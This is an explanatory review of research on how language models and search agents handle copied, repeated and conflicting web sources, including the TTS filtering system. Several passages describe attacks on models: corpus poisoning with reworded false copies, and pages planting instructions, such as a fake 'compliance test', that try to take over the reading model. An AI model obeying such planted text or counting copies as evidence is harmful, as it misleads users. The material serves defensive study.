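Even with an accurate reliability rating for every website, a model could make mistakes if several pages had copied the same claim. Agreement between sources is good evidence when they got their information independently. A copy adds no evidence if the person who made it would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true. But a model usually has only the text of each page, and a reworded copy can look just like an independent source.

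### Three reports or one

For example, an anonymous forum post says the Denver office of the invented Federal Dam Inspection Service will close. As before, the model initially assigns the closure a 10% probability and rates such a post four times as likely to appear when the office will close as when it won't.

In one version of the story, three employees who have never been in touch each post news of the closure. Each post multiplies the odds by 4, so they rise from 1:9 to 64:9, a probability of 88%. In another version, one employee posts the news and two websites reword it, so the odds rise only to 4:9, a probability of 31%. A model that mistakes the copies for separate reports will still arrive at 88%, and will probably state the closure as a fact.

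The value of a copy depends on whether anyone checked the claim before repeating it. A website that republishes everything is as likely to repeat a false rumour as a true one, so its copy leaves the odds unchanged. If the website's editor phones the agency first, and would publish 80% of true rumours but only 40% of false ones, its copy doubles the odds from 4:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47%. Pages by different authors aren't necessarily independent, since three employees could make the same mistake by misreading the same memo.

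Copying also complicates active filtering. If a respectable newspaper repeats the forum post without checking it, the claim no longer comes only from a forum, but the evidence for it is the same. The usual tools don't help much. Leave-one-out gives each copy a score near zero, and a system that scores pages by how well they agree will rate the copies highly unless it recognises them as copies.

### Which type of source a model prefers

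Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, compared the effect of repetition with the effect of a source's type. They showed 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, 7,440 pairs of tables. Both tables in a pair described the same invented subject, such as a person or building, but differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The model had to choose between the two values, labelled A and B.

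The sources were invented too, so the models couldn't know their reputations. These sources included town newspapers, government agencies, private individuals and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505. Putting the facts in tables removed any differences in writing style.

Instead of having the models write an answer, the researchers read the probabilities they gave to A and B. The preference for the source of A over the source of B is

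P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

For example, a model might give value A a probability of 50% without sources, and 65% when a government agency supplies A and a social media user supplies value B. Its preference for the agency is then 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% removes the effect of any preference for A itself. The researchers also presented every pair in both orders, because many models favour one position.

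All 13 models preferred a fact with any kind of source to one marked "No source available". Overall, the models ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, above individuals and social media users. Eleven models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to both individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

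This seems to conflict with the Learn2Discern results, where a news outlet's reliability made almost no difference. But a government agency and an anonymous account are much easier to tell apart than two real newspapers, and here the models had no other information to use.

Schuster and colleagues also added the option "Can't be answered". When the models had no sources and two equally plausible values, this was the sensible choice, but eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%.

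### Counting text instead of sources

The researchers then gave social media a majority over the government in three ways. The last column shows how much the average preference changed compared with having one table on each side.

| Support for the social media answer | Separate sources | Copies of the table | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table naming two users | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from different users | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
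| Two identical tables from the same user | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |

The models still preferred the government's answer when two users shared one table, but all 13 switched to the social media answer when the table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user.

The models were therefore responding mainly to the repeated text. Giving the second table a new author added only about 4 points to the effect of repeating it. The models gave far too much credit to a user who posted the same thing twice and too little to a second user, who might have independent knowledge.

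Repetition had less effect when the models were told to identify the sources behind each answer and assess their credibility, and that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". In most cases, however, the models still didn't return to their original ranking of sources.

These were exact copies, which software can easily remove before a model reads them. Reworded copies are harder to catch. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tested models on groups of web documents and found that paraphrased repeats could also influence their answers. Contradictory evidence weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it, and larger models changed their answers less. The documents didn't show who had published them or when, so the models couldn't have used a source's reputation to discount the repeats.

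### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues' remedy trains a copy of a model to match the original. The original answers a question with one table on each side. The copy is given the same question with one table repeated, and training moves its probabilities towards the original's. A smaller part of the training keeps the copy's answers the same when nothing is repeated.

The study tried this on Gemma 3 4B, one of its smallest models, using newspapers and individuals as sources. It then prompted the model to consider credibility and tested it on government agencies and social media users, which were not in the training data.

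| Comparison | Preference for government, before → after | Effect of repetition, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Government and no source | 29.6 → 21.5 points | 45.9 → 9.6 points |
| Government and social media | 3.4 → 9.1 points | 33.2 → 7.2 points |

In the comparison with an unattributed fact, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. Repetition no longer outweighs the preference for the government in either comparison, though the margin against social media is only about 2 points.

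This result is good when the reports are copies, but the same lesson would be harmful when they are independent. A model that learns to ignore a second identical table may also ignore a second witness who saw the same thing. How much the second report should count depends on where it came from, and the training examples give a model no reason to check. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether the method works in more realistic settings. Their models also had to choose an answer immediately, without written reasoning.

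### When copies fill the search results

Daily News' *EchoNet Benchmark Tests 9 Open LLMs on Spotting Misinformation in Agentic Search* describes a test that more closely resembles web search. A developer gave nine open models search results that included misinformation and manipulated rankings. The models easily spotted isolated lies, but their average accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when a real source was surrounded by several fake pages making the same false claim.

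Results differed widely between models. According to Daily News, GLM 5.2 and Qwen3.8 were never fooled by the fake pages, so the other models must account for most of the drop in the average. The seriousness of the drop is harder to judge because the account does not include the starting accuracy or the number of questions.

*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) found that copies of a false claim can mislead a model by keeping better evidence out of its context. The researchers tested search agents, models that choose their own searches and decide when to stop, on questions that required facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They added reworded copies of a false claim to a collection of 21 million passages and left the passage with the correct answer in place.

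Eight copies of a falsehood overturned between 58% and 73% of the answers that agents had previously got right. The agents included five base models and seven models that other researchers had trained to search. With eight copies, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was no safer than the 7-billion-parameter version. It adopted the false answer on 63% of the questions it had previously got right, compared with 61% for the smaller model.

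The next table separates cases where the agent found the passage with the correct answer from cases where it didn't. The ranges cover Qwen2.5 7B and two further-trained versions of it, on questions they had answered correctly before the copies were added.

| | One false page | Eight false pages |
|---|---|---|
| Agent found the correct passage | 53–72% | 20–31% |
| Adopted the false answer after finding it | 27–39% | 25–34% |
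| Adopted the false answer without finding it | 52–66% | 70–85% |

The main problem was that agents rarely found the correct passage. Each search returned only three passages, so copies could easily fill all three. Once an agent had found the correct passage, eight false pages did no more damage than one. Agents also stopped searching sooner when there were copies. Search-R1, one of the trained agents, averaged 2.49 searches per question without copies and 1.89 with eight false ones. Copies of the true answer reduced its searches by about the same amount.

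These figures may make the agents look better at weighing evidence than they are. An agent that finds the correct passage despite eight copies may have had an easier question or searched more carefully. A single search also never brings all eight copies into the context, whereas the models in Schuster and colleagues' test always saw both copies and the conflicting table. Repetition can therefore affect both which pages a model finds and how it weighs them.

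Ordinary training made the agents less willing to admit that they had found nothing. It rewards an answer that matches the correct one and gives a wrong answer the same zero as "I don't know", so an agent loses nothing by guessing. With the supporting passages removed, Qwen2.5 7B originally declined to answer 47% of the time, but only 3–14% after this kind of training.

Yang, Zeng and Li changed the rewards. A correct answer that the agent has found evidence for earns 1, declining an answerable question earns 0, and a wrong answer costs λ. If an agent has the evidence and its answer has probability p of being right, answering is better than declining when

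p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ at 3, for example, the agent should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Before this stage, the researchers trained it on examples of searches that continued past the copies to the original evidence. They also used true and false copies that differed only in the answer, which kept the agent from learning to recognise falsehoods by their style.

After the training, eight copies overturned 29–31% of previously correct answers in three models. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate was 30 to 44 percentage points lower than for the seven agents from other researchers. Nearly a third is still a lot, but the improvement suggests that a model should keep searching after it finds the first page with an answer.

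### Following the citations back

Sometimes the pages do contain clues about their common origin. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models use these clues. In one example, every page gives 1204 as the founding date of an invented place called Veramoor, and the citations lead back to a single anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. GPT-4o mini called the date widely documented, while Claude Opus 4.8 traced it to the guess.

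The main test has 100 claims of this kind, each with five pages, and 96 similar claims with at least two independent primary records. A grader model marks whether each answer presents the claim as established. The model being tested can hedge or explain where the claim came from, so its answer is closer to a summary than a choice between two letters would be.

The origin pages in this test can often be recognized by their style, as the Veramoor post can. Jiao and colleagues therefore ran another test in which every page had the same neutral style. They changed only two citations in each set, so that the pages led back to either one origin or two independent ones. The table shows how often nine of the 12 models stated the claim as a fact.

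| Model | Main test: weak origin | Main test: independent records | Neutral pages: one origin | Neutral pages: two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
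| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |

Five models did very well in the main test, but only three of them, GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus, also responded strongly to the citations alone. The other two, Haiku and Sonnet, had apparently been reacting to the weak wording of the origin page, and without it they stated most of the single-origin claims as facts. GPT-5.5's perfect score in the main test is slightly less impressive because the same model had been used to confirm that the origins were weak.

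In the neutral test, GPT-4.1 correctly identified the shared origin in 91 of 100 sets when asked. It still stated 89 of the 100 claims as facts, including at least 80 whose shared origin it could identify. Among the six models that most often presented weak claims as established in the main test, 79% of the answers that did so appealed to agreement between sources.

A short label in a briefing can preserve a model's judgement that a claim has a weak origin, which might otherwise be lost. Asked directly, GPT-4o recognised 97 of the 100 weak-origin claims. When it answered from its own briefing, without the pages, it stated 76 of them as facts. Adding its own label to the briefing reduced that to 3. With labels from Opus, four OpenAI models stated none of 400 weak claims as facts and accepted all 384 well-supported ones.

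The label has to be right, though. When a weaker model wrongly labelled claims as independent, the answering models stated them as facts in 159 of 164 cases. Every set also showed which pages cited which, but on the web a page may copy another without linking to it. A system would then have to infer the connection from dates, quotations or similar wording.

### Presenting a disagreement or leaving a source out

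LaunderBench would pass a summary that says "One anonymous post dates Veramoor to 1204, but its author was guessing." The SMeL Test would probably fail it for using the post at all. A grader that rewards summaries for covering every position in their sources would instead penalise a summary that left the date out.

Which of these standards is appropriate depends on why the sources disagree. If residents of Denver disagree about whether the inspection service should move its office, a good summary presents both views, since neither is an error. If one page is out of date, like the article with the six offices, adding dates resolves the conflict. A hoax about the agency's budget makes a factual claim that was never true. Giving it a sentence beside the official figure can suggest a controversy where there is none, as Google's overviews sometimes did with conspiracy theories about 15-minute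 cities.

When a disputed claim belongs in a summary, the number of pages repeating it is a poor guide to how much space it should get. "Three websites report that the Denver office will close" may be accurate, but it can lead readers to count three independent sources. "Three websites repeat an anonymous forum post about the Denver office closing" describes the same pages and gives readers a much better idea of the evidence. If the model can't tell whether the websites copied one another, it shouldn't describe their agreement as confirmation.

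## Truthful Text Summarization: removing sources before writing

A model that writes from a mix of good and bad pages has to judge the pages and use them at the same time, and models often use text that they have just called unreliable. Truthful Text Summarization (TTS), a system that Jiang and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, separates the two jobs. It scores the sources first and gives the writing model only those that score high enough, so the model can't repeat facts from the pages that were left out.

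TTS scores each page only by how well its claims fit with those of the other pages, so it doesn't need source labels, reputations or known answers.

### How TTS scores a source

1. The system sets one source aside, and a language model drafts a summary from the others.
2. The model splits this draft into atomic claims.
3. For each claim, the model records whether each source supports it, contradicts it or takes no position.
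4. The system scores the source that it set aside by comparing its positions with those of the other sources.
5. After scoring every source in this way, the system removes those below a cutoff, usually 0.06, and the model writes a new summary from the rest.

TTS leaves a source out of the draft used to test it so that the test is fair, whereas the leave-one-out scores described earlier measure influence. If a page contributed to that draft, its author could fill the draft with claims that the page supports. Writing a separate draft for every source would be slow, so in practice TTS splits the sources at random into two groups and tests each group on claims from the other group's draft.

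The scoring rule comes from peer prediction, a branch of economics that studies how to reward honest reports when nobody can check the answers. The simplest method is to reward people for agreeing with each other, but then everyone can earn the reward by always giving the same answer. TTS therefore subtracts the agreement that two sources would show even if they paid no attention to the claims. For source i, another source j and claim k, the score is

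S(i on claim k, j on claim k) − S(i on claim k+1, j on claim k+2)

S is 1 if both sources take the same position, and 0 if they differ or if either takes none. After the last claim, the numbering starts again at the first. The system averages the result over all claims and then over all the other sources.

Suppose there are four claims, and sources A and B both support the first two and contradict the last two. TTS normally shuffles the claims, but this example keeps them in order:

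| Claim | A and B on this claim | A on the next claim, B on the one after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes and yes: 1 | Yes and no: 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes and yes: 1 | No and no: 1 | 0 |
| 3 | No and no: 1 | No and yes: 0 | 1 |
| 4 | No and no: 1 | Yes and yes: 1 | 0 |

The average is 0.5. Source C supports all four claims. It agrees with B on two of them, but it also agrees with B twice when their answers on different claims are compared, so its score against B is 0. Two sources that both supported every claim would also score 0 against each other, even though they always agreed.

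With so few claims, the scores depend on the order of the claims. If the true and false claims alternated, A and B would score 1. With many claims, half of them true, the score settles near 0.5.

### Good sources with low scores

Jiang and colleagues derive a formula for the average score. In a simplified form, where each source behaves the same way on every claim, it is

expected score = 2π(1 − π) × cᵢ × cⱼ × ηᵢ × ηⱼ

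Here π is the share of claims that are true, and c is the probability that a source takes a position on a claim. A source's informativeness, η, is how often it supports true claims minus how often it supports false ones. For A and B, π is 0.5 and the other quantities are 1, which gives 0.5. Source C supports true and false claims equally often, so its η is 0.

Under this formula, honest sources can score below the cutoff of 0.06. If 80% of the claims are true, and every source has an informativeness of 0.8 but takes a position on only half of the claims, the expected score is 0.32 × 0.25 × 0.64, or about 0.05.

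Scores also shrink when nearly all the claims are true, because 2π(1 − π) approaches 0. Seven accurate pages that agree on everything could all fall below the cutoff, although none needs removing. Jiang and colleagues call the score robust to such an imbalance, which may be true of how it ranks sources but isn't true of a fixed cutoff. They suggest adjusting the cutoff to the type of query but leave this for later work. A system could also skip the filtering when no page contradicts another.

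### When honesty is the best strategy

The system's name refers to a result about the people who write web pages. In the paper's model, an author decides whether to put effort into checking the facts, and then whether to report them honestly. The author wants the page to appear in the summary and would lie if lying worked better.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough claims, checking the facts and reporting them honestly does at least as well as any other strategy, and strictly better than any strategy that ignores the facts. If the cutoff is in the right place, honesty also beats every strategy that misreports more than a chosen share of the claims, because false reports reduce informativeness. An author who reverses a quarter of the findings halves the page's expected score.

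The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The claims are independent of one another, so a page that gets one wrong isn't more likely to get the next one wrong too.
- Once it is settled whether a claim is true, the sources' positions on it are independent. They agree because they have found the same facts, and not because one has copied another.
- On average, the other sources are informative.
- Appearing in the summary is worth more to an author than the cost of checking.

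The model also treats what a page leaves out as fixed instead of chosen, so it doesn't account for sources that mislead by omission, which is common. For example, a hotel can mislead guests without making a false claim by not mentioning the building site next door.

"Enough claims" can also mean thousands. In the main test on Natural Questions, good pages had an average score of about 0.107, which is 0.047 above the cutoff. The paper's bound says that the probability of a score falling at least t below its average is at most exp(−2Kt²/9), where K is the number of claims. To guarantee that such a page passes 95% of the time, the bound requires about 6,100 claims, far more than a summary contains. This is a worst-case bound, and experiments show that the system works well with many fewer claims, though the theorem does not establish this.

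### Five good pages and two bad ones

Jiang and colleagues tested TTS on 1,100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, and 1,299 from ClashEval, which covers six subjects including news and drugs. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the sources:

- four accurate paraphrases of a long reference answer, in different styles
- one correct but very short answer
- one deceptive page that presents a wrong answer with at least 15 invented details
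- one page that presents the wrong answer and also contains instructions intended to take over the model that reads it.

The paper calls this a "six-document" pool, but it lists seven documents. A smaller follow-up test used three paraphrases, which does make six.

A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ran TTS and three simpler methods. The first summarized all the sources, and the second did the same with an added instruction to include only claims that most sources support. The third split an ordinary summary into claims, kept those that most sources supported, and wrote a new summary from them. In the table, "accuracy" is the share of summaries that answer the question correctly, and "precision" is the share of the summaries' claims that the reference answer supports.

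| Method | Natural Questions: accuracy | Natural Questions: precision | ClashEval: accuracy | ClashEval: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 40.8% | 15.6% | 49.3% |
| Majority prompt | 27.5% | 43.4% | 30.2% | 58.7% |
| Majority claims | 38.6% | 50.1% | 38.4% | 63.6% |
| TTS | 72.3% | 76.1% | 77.1% | 86.2% |

The ordinary summaries were usually wrong even though five of the seven pages had the right answer. The instructions in the last page probably caused many of these errors. Since every pool contained both bad pages, the results don't show how much TTS gained by removing the instructions and how much by removing the false facts. A filter that only detected planted instructions might have achieved some of this improvement.

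Another disadvantage of the majority-claims method is that it starts from an ordinary summary. If false claims from a bad page have already replaced true ones in that summary, the method can delete the false claims but can't restore the true ones.

Some of the remaining failures were refusals to answer. In the follow-up test on 300 of the Natural Questions, the ordinary summary gave 232 wrong answers, while TTS gave 53 and declined to answer 35 questions.

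When the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash ran every step on these 300 questions, the majority prompt's accuracy rose from 24.3% to 39.7%, while TTS's fell from 70.7% to 66.7%. This reduced TTS's advantage from 46 percentage points to 27. The advantage may be smaller still with current models, which are much stronger than either of these.

The average scores in the main test separate the full, accurate pages clearly from the rest:

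| Source | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Four accurate paraphrases | 0.103–0.108 | 0.094–0.096 |
| Short correct answer | 0.039 | 0.053 |
| Page with planted instructions | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Deceptive page | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The short page with the correct answer has an average score below the cutoff, as expected from the formula for a page that takes few positions. Removing it did little harm here because four longer pages contained the same answer. Removing it would do more harm if it were an official notice and the other pages were guesses.

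TTS used about 174,000 input tokens per question, plus 130,000 tokens of reasoning and output, and cost about $0.07 per question. Running it on every query would cost $28 million a month for the search engine in Ye and Yoganarasimhan's example, which handles 400 million queries a month. Jiang and colleagues suggest running TTS on only a sample of queries and using the results to build a reputation for each source.

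### Four sources that contradict everything

Peer prediction should be hard for sources to defeat just by agreeing with each other. To test this, Jiang and colleagues added four colluding sources to the ClashEval questions. Each contained a fake "compliance test" instructing any model that read it to report that the page contradicts the claim. The other sources were one page with planted instructions and either two or three accurate pages (the text says two, but the table of scores lists three).

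Scoring sources by how often they matched the majority gave the colluders the highest scores, and only 9.5% of the resulting summaries had the right answer. TTS gave the colluders scores close to 0, because a source that contradicts everything is as uninformative as source C. TTS's accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 7.7% for an ordinary summary.

The colluders still lowered the accurate pages' scores to about 0.03, because each page's score is an average over all the others, and four of those contributed almost nothing. With the usual cutoff of 0.06, the accurate pages would typically have failed too. This test used a cutoff of 0.01, but a search engine wouldn't know in advance when to lower it.

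Colluders who told a consistent false story would be much harder to stop. Suppose honest pages support claims 1 and 2 and contradict claims 3 and 4, while dishonest pages do the reverse. With the claims taken in that order, two pages from the same group score 0.5 when compared, and two from different groups score −0.5. With four honest pages and two dishonest ones, each honest page averages 0.1 and each dishonest page −0.3. With four dishonest pages and two honest ones, the scores are reversed, and TTS removes the honest pages.

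The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the other sources are informative on average. The main tests also exclude it, because five of the seven sources were always correct. These tests show that TTS can find a reliable majority when there is one.

### Copies and real web pages

Near-copies of one page violate the independence assumption. Jiang and colleagues recommend removing them before scoring, but the experiments on repeated falsehoods showed that reworded copies are hard to recognise.

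In the main tests, the model wrote all four accurate sources by rewording the same reference answer, with instructions to keep every name, date and number. Four journalists who had researched a subject separately would include different details and make different mistakes, so their pages would agree less often.

A small study on real web pages suggests that this matters. The researchers found 43 questions with at least three accurate pages and one that conflicted with them. For each question, they planted instructions in one inaccurate page and, where necessary, had a model write another deceptive page. TTS answered 65.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 46.3% for both an ordinary summary and majority claims, and 29.3% for the majority prompt. These percentages fit 41 questions rather than 43, which would mean TTS got 27 right and the ordinary summary 19.

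On average, however, the accurate pages scored between 0.049 and 0.065, the deceptive page scored 0.047, and the page with planted instructions scored 0.021. TTS therefore detected the attack on the model but could hardly tell a page with wrong facts from one with the right facts. Many of the conflicts in this collection were only outdated facts or small differences in dates, and a recheck by a strong model flagged about 23% of the labels as questionable. The study is too small and noisy to show how well TTS works on the web, but it gives no reason to expect the clear separation seen in the main tests.

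### A source that stands alone

Jiang and colleagues discuss a case in which ten sources make one claim and an equally plausible source makes the opposite claim. They accept that agreement between sources gives no reason to prefer the lone source, even if it is right.

"Truthful Text Summarization" proposes weighting each source by its reputation, so that agreeing with a trusted outlet counts for more. According to the paper, this would let one trusted source outweigh many weak ones. But each source's score uses only the weights of the other sources. If a trusted page contradicts all ten others on every claim, its weight can push their scores below the cutoff but can't raise its own, because no other source agrees with it. To keep such a page, the system would have to exempt trusted pages from scoring.

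The paper's second reassurance is that TTS doesn't penalize a page for unique information, since an extra fact contradicts nobody. That is true of the fact itself, but to score well the page also has to take positions on the other sources' claims. Suppose an anonymous employee of the Federal Dam Inspection Service posts only that managers approved dams nobody had visited. The post takes no position on the agency's founding date or number of offices, so its score will be close to 0 and TTS will remove it.

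Fan fiction could score higher if it borrowed the agency's real history and added an invented grant programme, because it would support most of the encyclopedia's claims. If the story passes the cutoff, all of it goes to the writing model, including the invented programme. TTS removes whole sources, not individual claims, so a mostly accurate page can still add a falsehood to the summary.

TTS also needs enough sources to compare. The SMeL filtering task has only two relevant documents, and their agreement or disagreement can't show which is the encyclopedia and which is the story. For a company like Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, there may be only one detailed page.

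### Reliability across many questions

An earlier system, Reliability-Aware RAG, estimates each source's reliability by comparing its answers with those of other sources over many questions (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*). To answer a new question, it takes a vote weighted by reliability. TTS judges each source from the pages for one question and either keeps or removes it, whereas the weighted vote can include a less reliable source but give it little weight.

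A long record can let a lone correct source outweigh several incorrect ones. For a yes-or-no question, if the sources are independent and both answers are equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives a source that is right with probability r a weight of ln(r/(1 − r)). One source that is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, while ten sources that are right 55% of the time have a combined weight of 2.01. If the ten all disagree with the one, the lone source wins the weighted vote and has a 72% chance of being right.

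Finding r without knowing the right answers is difficult because sources that copy one another can look reliable. It also requires a record of each source's past answers. A newspaper may have answered thousands of questions, but a website built last month for one fictitious company has answered none.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use people's judgements to decide which side of a disagreement to trust. Their system, TrustPropRAG, gives each document a trust score τ between 0 and 1. It chooses the scores to minimise a total penalty, which includes a term for each related pair:

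- (τᵢ − τⱼ)² if the two documents support each other or come from the same source
- (τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² if they contradict each other.

For two contradictory documents, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 avoid the penalty just as well as 0.1 and 0.9, so the contradiction alone does not show which document is right. User ratings decide between them, and the penalties spread each rating to related documents that nobody has rated. This could protect a small group of honest pages from a larger dishonest group if users had rated some of them correctly.

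### Removing a source or warning the writer

TrustPropRAG can use its trust scores to choose documents before the model writes, to tell the model how far to trust each document, or both. Li and Chen compared these options on 300 questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Half of the questions came with false documents written to contradict the right answer. The model always received five documents.

| Use of trust scores | Correct answers | True documents among the five |
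|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 54% |
| Tell the writing model | 35% | 54% |
| Choose the documents | 41% | 87% |
| Both | 46% | 88% |

Choosing the documents helped more than warning the model about them, and doing both was best. The two middle rows differ by only about 18 questions, so their order is less certain than the advantage of doing both. Warnings probably remained useful because about one in eight of the chosen documents was still false.

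The system had substantial help in computing its trust scores. It used simulated ratings for 30% of the documents, and the researchers put true and false documents into separate invented source groups, which gave it a strong clue about which documents were true. In another comparison, removing those groups lowered the share of correct answers from 49% to 44%, still well above the 31% that an ordinary system achieved.

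A simpler filter can also help. In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) had each model rate documents from 0 to 5 for relevance and then, in a separate step, answer from the best ones. On questions with conflicting Google results, this raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 56.1% to 63.7% when it could use three documents. When it could use ten, almost none had to be left out, and the gain was only 1.3 percentage points. This suggests that the benefit came mainly from leaving documents out rather than from putting the best ones first.

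Lee and colleagues then added checks closer to the idea behind TTS. One rated how consistent each document was with the others, and another looked for conflicts and favoured recent information and the majority view. Accuracy on the same questions was 65.8%, not reliably better than with relevance alone, and on a second set it was slightly lower. These checks were cruder than TTS's scoring, and the sources weren't mostly copies of one reference answer. Even so, the result is a reason to compare TTS with a simple relevance filter, which wasn't done in its own tests.

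Relevance is a poor guide to truth, though. In another test, Lee and colleagues mixed good passages either with passages from other questions or with passages that argued for a plausible wrong answer. The relevance filter raised Mistral's accuracy from 71.4% to 78.2% in the first case and from 41.6% to 47.8% in the second. Even with the filter, accuracy was about 30 points lower when the bad passages were on topic. In the SMeL Test's terms, the filter could discard filler but still let through many red herrings.

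Fixed ratings for types of source avoid this problem when the type is known. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* multiplies each document's relevance by a number that depends on who published it. In a test on 120 health documents, precision among the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72. A trusted page could keep its place even if every other page contradicted it, but an anonymous whistleblower would start with a low rating.

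If a system removes a source before writing, the summary can't mention that source, even in a warning. The system could give the writing model a short note about each removed page, with its main claim and the reason for removing it. The model could then tell readers what was removed and why, but the note would also put the doubtful claim back into the context, where the model might use it.
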